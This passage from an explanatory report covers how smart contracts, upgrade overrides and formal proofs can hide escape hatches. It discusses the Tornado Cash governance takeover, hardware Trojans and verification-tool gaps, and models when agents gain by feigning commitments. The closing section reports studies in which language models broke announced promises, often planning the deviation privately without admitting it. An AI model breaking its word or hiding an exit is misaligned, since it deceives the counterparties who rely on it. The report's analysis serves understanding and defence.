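These counts are a poor guide to how much money is exposed, because about 90 percent of the contracts that Qasse and colleagues studied had received only a single transaction. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines the 500 contracts that hold the most ether. Those with signs of an administrator key together hold about 2.5 million ether. This estimate is rough because it includes contracts whose records show a change of owner, even if the owner can do almost nothing, and leaves out all tokens other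 than ether.

Much less is known about who controls upgrades. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) leaves for future research whether developers control them by vote, shared wallet or single key. Even for one contract, it can be hard to tell who has control. Proxies have a standard place to store the administrator's address, but *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) found 19,619 contracts, nearly half of those it studied, that leave it empty. Often the developers let the contract's ordinary owner upgrade it instead, so a counterparty that checks only the standard place will see no administrator.

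The override may be in the blockchain underneath the contract. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains, of which 16 had a working function for freezing funds and another 19 could add one with minor changes.

L2BEAT, a site that rates bridges and other systems built around Ethereum, grades them by how much trust their design requires. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale for bridges, with 26 questions that each score a deployed bridge from 1 to 5. Two of these questions concern upgrades and refer to a *timelock*, a contract that delays an approved change for a set time.

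| Score | Who can replace the code | How long a replacement must wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A timelock, an on-chain vote, or nobody | At least 48 hours, with no bypass |
| 4 | (not used) | 24 to 48 hours |
| 3 | A shared wallet that needs most of its signers | 1 to 24 hours |
| 2 | A shared wallet that needs half its signers or fewer, or two out of three | Under 1 hour, or a guardian can skip the wait |
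| 1 | A single key | No wait |

Code that nobody can replace gets a 5 only if nobody can change the bridge's verifiers either, a condition KelpDAO's bridge would have failed. Some weaknesses reduce the overall score to 1 however good the rest is, such as a weak key that can replace the code with less than an hour's delay. The bond with an "upgrade" function has this weakness, and Drift's two-of-five council would too if the scale applied to exchanges.

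The case for such a scale comes from 72 attacks on bridges between 2021 and July 2026. Since 2023, attacks in which the code worked as intended have accounted for 88 percent of the money lost. There were 29 such attacks over the whole period, and in 21 of them anyone could have seen the weakness on the blockchain beforehand. However, Ahmadvand and colleagues built the scale from the same attacks and had no comparison group of bridges that nobody attacked, so they can't say how well a low score predicts a theft. The blockchain also doesn't show how people store a key. When the team sent its findings to operators, the most common objection was that what looked like a single key was split among several people.

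### Why not remove every override?

Balancer's pools had a pause function that expired after a fixed time, so that each pool would eventually be beyond anyone's control. When attackers exploited the rounding flaw in November 2025, Balancer managed to pause newer pools where the function still worked, but it had expired on the older ones. Elem and Talmon use the case to show a drawback of immutability, since Balancer couldn't save the pools it no longer controlled.

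KelpDAO says that its pause blocked a second attempt to steal from its bridge, this time 40,000 rsETH worth about $95 million. Three days after the first theft, the security council of Arbitrum, another blockchain, froze about $71 million of the stolen funds, according to Rekt News. Some contracts have legal reasons to stay changeable, such as having to update a blacklist when the rules change, according to *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026), a survey of tokens that stand for real-world assets. The survey also warns that anyone who steals such a contract's administrator key can replace its logic and take users' money.

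An override has to be fast to stop a theft. In 52 cases that Elem and Talmon examined closely, small groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to act, councils with a formal mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Despite being slower, the councils had a higher average success rate than the key holders, 54 percent compared with 38 percent. However, there were only nine council cases, and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

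But stopping a theft does not require the ability to move money within 30 minutes. Ahmadvand and colleagues advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from the keys that move its assets. Operators can then stop the bridge quickly while keeping code changes slow.

### Delays that let users leave

With a timelock, the administrator first announces a change on the blockchain. The contract records the change and the time, and does not allow it to take effect until a delay has passed. During the delay, users can read the announcement and withdraw their money.

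MakerDAO relied on this when it judged the false DAI equation to be harmless. Barry and Kirstein mentioned a second safeguard, a shutdown that an honest minority of voters could trigger to unwind the system in an orderly way. Elem and Talmon report that Sky, as MakerDAO is now called, has since deprecated the shutdown. Users who rely on the 2022 description are therefore counting on a protection that Sky no longer supports.

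Without a delay, there is usually no time to react. In four of the seven bridge attacks for which Ahmadvand and colleagues know the timing, the theft came within an hour of the attackers' change to the bridge, and in one of them it came after 24 seconds. Drift had no delay.

A delay protects the bond's counterparty less than it protects a depositor, because the counterparty has no money in the contract to withdraw. If upgrades need seven days' notice, the agent can announce one on day 0 and have its tokens back on day 7. The counterparty can stop shipping goods when it sees the announcement, but it can't recover what it has already shipped. The delay would have to be at least 30 days to keep the tokens locked until day 30 against any upgrade announced after the agent locks them. Even then, the agent could announce the upgrade a month before it locks the tokens, so the counterparty has to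 check for pending upgrades.

A timelock can also fail to protect users. Guardians at some applications can skip the delay, and Ahmadvand and colleagues score such a delay only 2 out of 5, however long it is. Any change that shortens the delay must itself wait out the old delay. If the administrator can pause withdrawals, it can announce a harmful change and then pause the contract so that users can't withdraw before the change takes effect. A pause therefore needs a time limit, or users need a way to withdraw that the pause can't block.

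### What an honest declaration looks like

Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of analysis, recommends writing down every party that a system trusts and what goes wrong if that party is compromised. For an override, the counterparty needs to know who holds the power, what the holder can do with it, how long the holder must wait, and what remains guaranteed after its use. A version of the bond with three overrides might come with this declaration:

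| Power | Holder | What the holder can do | Delay | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the code | A council wallet that needs 3 of 5 signatures | Install any code at the bond's address | 7 days, during which the counterparty can cancel | Nothing, once the new code is running |
| Pause | Any one council member | Stop all payments, once, for up to 10 days | None | No tokens move, the counterparty can still cancel a replacement, and all deadlines move back by the length of the pause |
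| Report that the counterparty has accepted the work | 2 of 3 named verifiers | Return tokens to the agent early | None | At most 10 tokens leave at once, and 10 more each day |

The ten-day pause leaves enough time for a repair to go through its seven-day wait. The limit on early releases follows a formula from Ahmadvand and colleagues. If V is the amount at risk, C₀ the amount that can leave immediately, *r* the amount that becomes available each day, and Δ the number of days until somebody stops the contract, then

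loss ≤ min(V, C₀ + *r*Δ).

If the verifiers sign a false report and a council member pauses the bond a day later, the counterparty loses the security of at most 10 + 10 × 1 = 20 of the 100 tokens. This bound holds only if nobody can raise the limit first, as the attackers did at Drift.

A prover can check most of the table. For the first row, the specification needs a rule about the stored logic address:

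```
for every f:   logic′ = logic
               or  ( f = upgrade  and  caller = council
                     and  the announcement of logic′ is at least 7 days old
                     and  the counterparty has not cancelled it )
```

This rule would have caught the agent's "upgrade" function, which the no-exit rule allowed, provided the prover checks the proxy together with its logic. The specification must also require that the counterparty's call to cancel always succeeds while a change is waiting, and that no function changes the length of the delay or the council's address.

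LayerZero Labs' report gives a real example of the last column. According to the report, someone who took over the administrator role of the company's verifier contract could delay messages and take or redirect the fees the contract had collected, but could not forge a signature or change the list of signers. A user can decide whether that is acceptable without having to trust the administrator.

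The agent can no longer promise unconditionally that it cannot take the tokens back before day 30. The specification supports a weaker promise, that the agent cannot do so unless two verifiers report that the counterparty has accepted the work, or the council installs new code that the counterparty has had seven days to cancel.

A proof can't establish who the council members are. Five addresses may all belong to the agent, so Ahmadvand and colleagues don't treat separate addresses as evidence of separate people. Giving the power to a large body of voters doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can take over the governance, as happened to the privacy service Tornado Cash in 2023. The declaration therefore has to name people or organisations whose independence the counterparty can check outside the blockchain.

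## Has anyone hidden behaviour in a specification gap on purpose?

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Balancer, IronFleet's developers or Cryspen left their gaps on purpose. Among the documented cases of deliberately hidden behaviour, the only real theft, at Tornado Cash, involved no formal proof. In the cases where a formal tool approved code with hidden behaviour, researchers had planted that behaviour to show that this could be done.

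### Tornado Cash: different code after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' funds to hide where they came from. Holders of its token, TORN, govern it by voting on proposals. Each proposal is a contract with public source code, and voters approve its address. The governance contract then runs whatever code is at that address, with its own full authority.

In May 2023 somebody submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash's governance that, according to Molly White's newsletter, would have penalised participants who cheated. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* reports that it was purportedly the same as an upgrade that voters had already passed. But it had an extra emergency function that let the proposer delete the contract, according to Composable Security, a Polish auditing firm. After the vote, the proposer did so and put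 different code at the same address.

When the governance contract ran the new code on 20 May, it credited 10,000 locked tokens to each of several accounts the attacker had prepared, although those accounts had locked none. According to samczsun, an analyst quoted by ForkLog, the attacker gained 1.2 million votes, compared with about 700,000 legitimate ones.

Reports of the amount taken differ, partly because the attacker sold the tokens gradually. ForkLog reports that the attacker took 483,000 TORN and had sold 379,300 of them for 375 ether, or $0.68 million. OpenZeppelin (2023) estimates the amount at about $750,000. Fortune reports that by 26 May the attacker had sold about 470,000 tokens and sent 572 ether through Tornado Cash itself. That ether was worth just over $1 million at ForkLog's exchange rate, which agrees with Fortune's own figure. The attacker proposed to hand control back,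 and The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports 517,000 votes in favour and none against. The attacker had enough votes to block the proposal, so the token holders regained control only because the attacker allowed it.

Nobody had proved anything about the proposal, and voters relied on the claim that it matched an earlier one. Anyone who compared the two versions would have seen the extra function. A correct proof about the approved code would not have protected the voters, because the governance contract ran different code. The contract could have recorded a hash of the code at the time of the vote and run only code that matched it. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune that proposals need audits but that the industry had no such practice, and that auditing every proposal would be slow and expensive.

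An upgrade in March 2024 made this kind of replacement much harder on Ethereum. A contract can now delete its own code only in the transaction that created it, according to EVM Threat Models, a reference site on attacks. An author can therefore no longer swap a proposal's code this way after voters have had days to read it. Some other blockchains that run the same kind of contract may not have adopted the new rule. Consensys' *Ethereum Evolved* attributes the rule partly to a planned change in how Ethereum stores its data. The rule does not affect proxies, whose administrators can still replace the code openly.

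The risk was known before 2023. *Announcing the Winners of the Underhanded Solidity Contest* (Heintel, 2020) lists a fourth-placed entry that used the same method to take over a shared wallet. The contest rewards innocent-looking code with a hidden flaw. That year, the Solidity team (2020) asked for upgrade mechanisms that seem to limit everyone but secretly leave a single account in control. The winning entry promised that any upgrade would wait a month, but invisible characters made the source code look different on screen from what the compiler read, and the upgrade took effect much earlier. In the second-placed entry, the administrator needed the owner's consent, which the contract recorded in a flag. The flag shared its storage with a token balance that the administrator could raise, so the administrator could set the flag. None of these entries came with a proof. A prover that checks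 compiled code could have caught the winning entry's flaw with a rule that upgrades wait a month. The second-placed entry would have satisfied the rule "no upgrade unless the consent flag is set", because the flag was set, even without the owner's consent.

### Circuits hidden in undefined behaviour

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip's design. Most Trojans in the research literature stay inactive until a rare event occurs, then make the chip break its specification. Nicole Fern, Kwang-Ting Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied Trojans that never break it. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, starts from the fact that nobody can state what billions of transistors should do at every moment. Engineers specify and test the behaviour that matters for the chip's function, and a Trojan can use the behaviour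 they leave unspecified.

Fern's smallest example is a circuit with a two-bit setting, which takes in some data and a secret key:

```
setting 00:   output = data
setting 01:   output = data combined with the key
setting 10:   output = data inverted
setting 11:   output = anything
```

Designers often write "anything" for cases they do not expect to matter, so that the software that turns the design into logic gates can choose whatever makes the circuit smallest. Fern's rigged version outputs the key itself at setting 11. A commercial equivalence checker, a formal tool that compares two versions of a design on every possible input, correctly accepted the rigged version as a match, because the original allows any output at that setting. If the promise is to keep the key secret, the rigged circuit satisfies C ⊆ S but not C ⊆ P, in the notation used for the bond.

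Fern then looked at a published design for a processor that does the main calculation in elliptic-curve cryptography, which many digital signatures use. The design contained 538 undefined bits, some of which left an output undefined during one step of the calculation. Fern connected that output to the secret key. The processor still gave the right final answer, but anyone watching the output during the calculation could read the key.

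To find the dangerous bits, Fern compared two copies of the processor that differed in a single undefined bit and used a solver to search for an input that made their outputs differ. This marked 35 bits as definitely dangerous, 272 as possibly dangerous and 231 as safe. Giving fixed values to the 35 made the module that contained them 0.04 percent larger, while fixing all of the module's undefined bits made it 8 percent larger.

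In other designs, the undefined behaviour is something the tests never check. Fern and Cheng (2015), in *Detecting hardware Trojans in unspecified functionality using mutation testing*, proposed finding it by inserting faults into a design and seeing which ones the tests miss. Fern's dissertation applies this to a controller for a serial port, a simple connection between devices. Of the 1,183 faults inserted, 110 passed all 80 tests. Fern set aside 78 of these because they changed nothing that an attacker could observe and none of the functions that the tests covered, which left 32 to review by hand.

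The three faults ranked most dangerous all made the controller put data on the wires it shares with the processor when the processor had not asked for any. No test failed, because the processor ignores those wires except during a read. Fern built a Trojan that put a chosen value on the wires during every write, then added a rule to the tests that the value on the wires may change only after a reset or in answer to a read. With this rule, the tests caught the three faults and the Trojan.

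Mutation testing exposed the unchecked behaviour, and the new rule exposed the Trojan. Fern found the gap first and designed the Trojan to fit it, so the experiment does not show how often the method would find a Trojan that somebody else had hidden.

Fern built a Trojan of this kind on a development board running Linux. Fern changed two components supplied by Xilinx, which makes the board's main chip, so that an ordinary user could read data that the administrator was copying in protected memory. The changes added about 1 percent to the circuitry. In a separate simulation of the same family of connections, more than 50 automatic checks for the communication standard were running, and none failed while the hidden channel carried data.

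Fern's last method avoids having to say what the undefined values should be. Let x be a value that the specification leaves undefined in situation U, and let f be the chip's outputs. A solver looks for any case that satisfies

U ∧ ( f(x = x₀) ⊕ f(x = x₁) ),

that is, a case in which U holds and changing x from x₀ to x₁ changes an output. For the serial-port controller, x could be the value on the shared wires and U the times when nobody is reading. Since a value that does not matter should not affect anything, a solution means that some circuit is using it. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, presented this approach. It works only for the pairs of x and U that somebody has listed, and Fern admits that a complete list may be impossible for a complex design.

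### Proofs about a translation

The equivalence checker accepted Fern's circuit because the specification was loose. A proof can also succeed because it is about a slightly different program. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into languages made for proofs, such as F*. If C* is the set of traces of the translated program, the proof establishes C* ⊆ S. This result applies to the real program only if the translation preserves all of its behaviour, so that C ⊆ C*.

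Kobeissi's *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, April 2026) tests hax with five deliberately chosen pieces of cryptographic code. Each compiles, passes ordinary functional tests and goes through the translation without a warning. Kobeissi sorts the problems into three classes.

In the first class, the translation changes what the program means. For example, when a number grows too large for its type, the translated program stops, but the released Rust program continues with a wrong number. The proof does not cover that behaviour, which can do damage.

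The second class covers operations that the proof language names without specifying what they do. One is bit rotation, a basic step in many ciphers. Kobeissi's example used the right rotations, but the prover had no information about the result except its type. Symbolic Software points out that a weak cipher with every rotation off by one would also pass verification.

The third class comes from statements that developers tell the prover to accept without proof. Kobeissi's code prepares a signing key and sets a bit to 1 when the standard requires 0. The next line tells the prover to assume that the bit is 0. This contradicts the code, so every later property passes vacuously. Creating and checking signatures still works, and only a test that inspects the prepared key would reveal the fault.

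These three examples passed complete verification in F*, but the other two, both about loops, did not. Symbolic Software blames an unrelated limit of the solver and says that in practice projects accept such loops without checking them fully. The problem with the loops is that hax needs a number that gets smaller on every pass, and it uses 0 if the developer gives none. In Cryspen's *verifying a real world rust crate* (2026), a January tutorial that uses a different proof language, Lean, the prover then requires a proof that 0 is less than 0, and verification fails until the developer supplies a better number. The loop examples are therefore dangerous mainly where a project skips the proof, as Cryspen's own library did for some modules.

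Cryspen had publicly addressed the general point before the paper. In February, Bhargavan listed hax itself, along with the Rust compiler and F*, among the things that need careful review and testing. Cryspen has since described several improvements, though not as a reply to Kobeissi. According to Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026), some specifications that hax cannot handle now produce an error. Earlier versions silently dropped them, so a developer could write the right property and never learn that it had not reached the prover. Cryspen's *Core-models* describes a new way to test hax's descriptions of Rust's standard library against the real library. The post still counts the translation among the trusted parts and says that Cryspen has yet to evaluate how well the tests prevent false proofs.

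Symbolic Software says that it told the maintainers about the loop problem before publishing and that its criticism does not concern "the project's intent". Kobeissi wrote the faulty examples, and neither account describes anyone using these gaps to deceive a user.

### Why intent is hard to prove

In all of these cases, the evidence of intent comes from outside the code. The Tornado Cash attacker used the hidden function, and the researchers published what they had done. Contest entrants have to explain their trick, and the Solidity team (2024) asked for the explanation in a separate file so that judges could read the code first. If an author neither uses an escape hatch nor admits to it, anyone who finds it will probably take it for an oversight. Deliberate cases could therefore be much more common than the few known examples suggest.

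The code itself is weak evidence of intent, because honest developers make the same mistakes. Kobeissi's planted assumption about the signing key resembles the false statement in Cryspen's library that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, which nobody has described as deliberate. The Tornado Cash proposal contained a function it did not need, but this is weak evidence too. Ordinary users had no reason to call Euler's "donateToReserves", and its developers appear to have added it in good faith. When Fern's solver finds an undefined value that affects an output, Fern concludes only that the design contains a Trojan or a bug.

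What people did beforehand is better evidence of intent. The Tornado Cash attacker had made sure in advance that they could reuse the proposal's address, and had prepared accounts to receive the votes. An honest proposer would have had little reason to do either. In the bond case, the agent's call to "migrate" on day 5 shows only that it wanted the tokens back then. It may have written the function for repairs and changed its mind later. Messages from before day 0 that discuss an early withdrawal would be much better evidence, but the counterparty is unlikely to see them.

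A counterparty's tests may have a good record against accidental faults and still do badly against an agent that has read them. Mutation testing assumes that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. Fern considers this reasonable for Trojans that are active much of the time, but not for those that wait for a rare trigger, because their designers chose the trigger to escape the tests.

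## When would an agent gain by feigning a commitment this way?

There are too few known cases to tell how often agents feign commitments, so another way to judge the risk is to ask when an agent would gain by doing so. Suppose the agent in the bond example knows what "migrate" does and knows that the specification omits it. It gains by feigning a commitment only if that serves it better than either deleting the function, which would bind it for real, or making no promise.

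### Why give up an option?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that an agent can gain by removing some of its own options, as when a buyer gets goods early by making a payment it cannot withdraw. His two conditions, which Huck and Müller (1998) restate in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, are that the commitment must be irreversible and that the other side must reliably learn of it.

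The buyer gets the early shipment because the supplier *believes* the payment is irreversible. Whether it really is matters only later, if the buyer wants the money back. An agent that feigns a commitment tries to get the benefit of seeming bound while remaining able to back out. This is tempting only if somebody would treat the agent better for being bound, the agent may want to back out, and the other side can't tell a real commitment from a feigned one.

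*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, warns that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship. Suppose an agent threatens that its contract will destroy both sides' deposits unless the other side pays. A hidden escape hatch protects the agent if the victim refuses. The victim would be glad to learn of the hatch, whereas the counterparty to a promise like the bond loses if one exists.

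### Programs that read each other

The survey credits R. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) with the idea that an agent can itself serve as a commitment device. Tennenholtz studied games between programs that read each other's code. In such a game, the players' programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the other programs stay the same.

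*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the standard payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Two ordinary players both defect and get 1 each.

Tennenholtz's CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Two copies get 3 each, and a player who switches to anything else gets at most 1. CliqueBot doesn't use proofs, so it has no specification that could omit an escape hatch. But renaming one variable in either copy ends the cooperation.

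A less brittle program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. (DupocBot, described earlier, is a version that limits the length of the proof.) Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, under which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*). Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The formal system can prove this from the programs' code, so by the theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate.

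Like DupocBot, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove the act its owner cares about, which is that the other program will cooperate with it. With a sound proof system, it therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A hypothetical program, WeakBot, instead requires a proof that the other program would cooperate with a program that *always* cooperates. An opponent can pass this test by cooperating with that one program and defecting against all others, including WeakBot.

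| Program | What it proves before it cooperates | Its payoff against this opponent | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | "The other program cooperates with me" | 1 | 1 |
| WeakBot | "The other program cooperates with one that always cooperates" | 0 | 5 |

WeakBot loses even though its proof is correct, and so does the bond's counterparty when it relies on a proof about "withdraw". A proved property protects the counterparty only if it guarantees the act the counterparty cares about. Otherwise, the other side can look for a program that satisfies the property without performing the act.

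The counterparty can't always copy FairBot and prove the act itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program's single output is the act, but the bond's counterparty cares about thirty days of events, some of them in other contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match, so the bookings could satisfy the contract and still leave the client with a useless trip. Their system stops the agent from choosing an easy theorem, because the enforcing software works out from the contract what each proof must show. But they note that a party could still propose clauses that unexpectedly favour it.

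Proving things about another program is also hard in practice. Lin and colleagues point out that no method can decide such questions for every program, so FairBot will defect against some programs that would have cooperated. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the opponent's code worked so badly in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored that code. Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that committing to code becomes difficult if others cannot inspect all of it or if someone can change it afterwards, as the owner of an upgradeable contract can.

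### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. A counterparty gains 4 if it relies on a real commitment and loses 6 if the agent releases itself. It gets 0 if it doesn't rely on the commitment at all. If it believes with probability *p* that the commitment is real, relying is worth

4p − 6(1 − p) = 10p − 6,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. Suppose the counterparty starts at 0.5, so it declines.

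The agent then presents the proof that "withdraw" fails before day 30. The proof holds whether or not the code includes "migrate", so the counterparty keeps its belief at 0.5 and should still decline.

Now suppose a better check catches half of all feigned commitments and passes every real one. Of 100 contracts, 50 are real and pass, and 25 of the 50 feigned ones also pass. A contract that passes therefore has a 50/75, or two-thirds, chance of being real. Relying on it is now worth about 0.67, so the counterparty goes ahead.

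For the agent, suppose that a successful release is worth 5 more than a real commitment, and that discovery leaves it 10 worse off. If the check catches feigned commitments with probability *d*, feigning earns on average

5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d,

which is negative once *d* exceeds one third.

| Share of feigned commitments the check catches | Counterparty's belief after a pass | Does it rely? | Agent's average gain from feigning, if a pass wins reliance |
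|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No | 5 |
| 20% | 0.56 | No | 2 |
| 50% | 0.67 | Yes | −2.5 |
| 90% | 0.91 | Yes | −8.5 |

If the check catches few feigned commitments and the counterparty already has doubts, the counterparty won't rely on the commitment, so feigning it gains the agent nothing. An agent gains most by feigning when most other agents are honest. If nine commitments in ten are real, the counterparty relies on them without any check, and an agent that feigns gets its payoff of 5. Others may then copy it until only 60 percent of commitments are real and counterparties stop relying on them.

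A weak check does not prevent this decline. If it catches 20 percent of feigned commitments, agents can feign until about 45 percent of the contracts on offer are fake. Of the contracts that pass the check, 40 percent are then fake, the same share that counterparties would face without a check.

If G is the gain from release and L the loss from discovery, an agent gains by feigning as long as *d* is below G/(G + L). L may be small for an AI agent. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and stop such agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that keeps partners honest over time. If L is 1 instead of 10, the agent gains by feigning until the check catches five in six feigned commitments. The expected loss also falls, from 10 to 5, if half of those who find "migrate" take it for a repair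 function and do nothing. The check then has to catch half of feigned commitments, instead of a third, to deter the agent.

Rejecting every suspicious contract can also mean rejecting real commitments. Suppose the check that catches half of the feigned commitments also rejects a quarter of the real ones. Then 37.5 real and 25 feigned contracts out of 100 pass. The counterparty's belief that a passing contract is real is exactly 0.6, and the check is useless to it.

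### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

The worked example takes the counterparty's initial belief as given. Game theorists have also studied cases where the two sides' behaviour and beliefs must be consistent with each other. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first player's move removes the advantage of committing first.

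Huck and Müller tested this with a two-player game in which a leader moves before a follower. Each chooses S or C. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader. If the follower sees the leader's move, the leader does best by committing to S, which earns 4.80. Otherwise, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader earns 3.20. Being able to commit gains the leader 1.60.

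Suppose the follower sees the move through a signal that is wrong 1 percent of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader played S will dismiss a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then earn 6.40 by playing C, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither player randomises, the only stable outcome is for both to play C.

The same thing can happen to the bond. A counterparty that is certain that the bond is binding will blame a bad result on the checking tool. An agent that knows this has a strong incentive to keep "migrate".

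Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on excluding random choices. With 1 percent noise, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. When the follower sees C, a cheating leader and a faulty signal are equally likely explanations. The follower then plays C about half the time, which is just enough to keep the leader from cheating more often. Commitment keeps most of its value in this equilibrium because the leader occasionally cheats, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal.

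Huck and Müller's results favour van Damme and Hurkens. Twenty leaders played each version of the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. The number who committed to S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1 percent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 percent noise. The published paper, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

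Reading a specification also takes effort, which noise doesn't capture. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if the follower must make even a small effort to see the leader's move. The logic is similar to that for noise. A follower who is sure what it would see won't bother to look, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to commit. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that in one kind of contest, if the follower can put in more effort to get a more precise signal, there is an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment.

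The experiment gives only modest reassurance about the bond. Huck and Müller generated the noise by having people draw numbered chips from an urn, so the leaders could not tamper with the noise, but an agent that writes its own specification chooses what the counterparty will fail to see.

### Fake committers

Evolutionary models don't assume that players reason carefully. They track which strategies spread when successful ones get copied. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can propose a deal before the game. The proposer pays to set up the deal, and anyone who accepts and then defects has to compensate the proposer. Some players always accept and cooperate, and some always refuse. Free-riders cooperate when asked but never pay to set up a deal. *Fake committers* accept the deal and then defect.

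Let *b* be the benefit of receiving cooperation, *c* the cost of giving it, *s* the cost of setting up the deal and δ the compensation. Two proposers who meet share the set-up cost on average, so each earns b − c − s/2. A proposer who meets a fake committer earns δ − c − s, and the fake committer earns b − δ. Two fake committers earn nothing from each other. Proposing has the edge if it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to be a proposer or a fake:

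(b − c − s/2) + (δ − c − s) > (b − δ) + 0, which simplifies to δ > c + ¾s.

If cooperating costs 3 and setting up the deal costs 0.4, the compensation must exceed 3.3. Once it is high enough, raising it further makes little difference, and a population of only fakes is very rare.

This assumes that every fake committer pays. If a fake has to pay only with probability *q*, Han and colleagues replace δ with q × δ. When one fake in three pays, the compensation has to exceed 9.9.

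The model fails more seriously for the bond, because the 100 locked tokens are themselves the compensation. An agent that calls "migrate" removes the money from which the counterparty could recover its loss, so the compensation is zero however large the bond. To deter this, the penalty would have to be somewhere the hatch can't reach, such as a second deposit in a contract that somebody else controls.

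Compensation does nothing about free-riders, who do well when deals are costly to set up. Han and colleagues found that proposers can bear a set-up cost three times as high if they insist that the other side share it. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* explores a strategy that reduces this cost by proposing a deal only when the player can't confidently predict what the other will do. A counterparty could similarly save effort by demanding proofs only from agents it has reason to doubt, although a careful faker would try to avoid raising doubts.

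### An exit with a price

An agent may have good reasons to want its tokens back on day 5, for instance to pay a debt before a lender seizes something worth far more. An unbreakable bond would then be worse for the agent than it needs to be. The economist Susanne Lohmann studied a similar problem in 1992. A government can keep inflation low by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but in a severe crisis that banker would do too little. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best arrangement sets this penalty above zero but low enough that the government will accept it in an extreme case.

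The bond could also have a declared exit that requires the agent to pay the counterparty 10. Suppose leaving early is normally worth 5 to the agent but 20 in an emergency, and the counterparty again gains 4 if the agent stays and loses 6 if it leaves.

| Type of bond | Normal times | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | Agent stays. Agent 0, counterparty 4 | Agent stays. Agent 0, counterparty 4 |
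| Declared exit, price 10 | Agent stays. Agent 0, counterparty 4 | Agent leaves. Agent 10, counterparty 4 |
| Hidden exit, no price | Agent leaves. Agent 5, counterparty −6 | Agent leaves. Agent 20, counterparty −6 |

With the declared exit, the counterparty always ends up with 4, as it would with an unbreakable bond, and the agent is better off in an emergency. The exit price has to be set so that the agent leaves only in an emergency. At 3 it would leave in normal times too, and at 25 it would never leave. A delay such as a timelock can also reduce the gain from leaving, because tokens that arrive a week late are worth less in an emergency.

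An honest agent that wants flexibility therefore doesn't need a hidden exit. A prover can check a declared exit, including that the counterparty receives the 10. If priced exits became common, an agent caught with an undeclared "migrate" would find it harder to claim that it only wanted room for emergencies.

### Do language models keep their commitments?

Some agents that make such commitments will be language models, and researchers have begun to test whether these models keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public announcements of their moves in six classic games, then let each model choose its actual move in private. The models broke the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, and most of them usually did so without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the models had not chosen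 to make these promises.

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every model wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. How often the models broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9 percent of the time in another, while Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. In the games with the most broken announcements, the private plan had already described the deviation more than 90 percent of the time.

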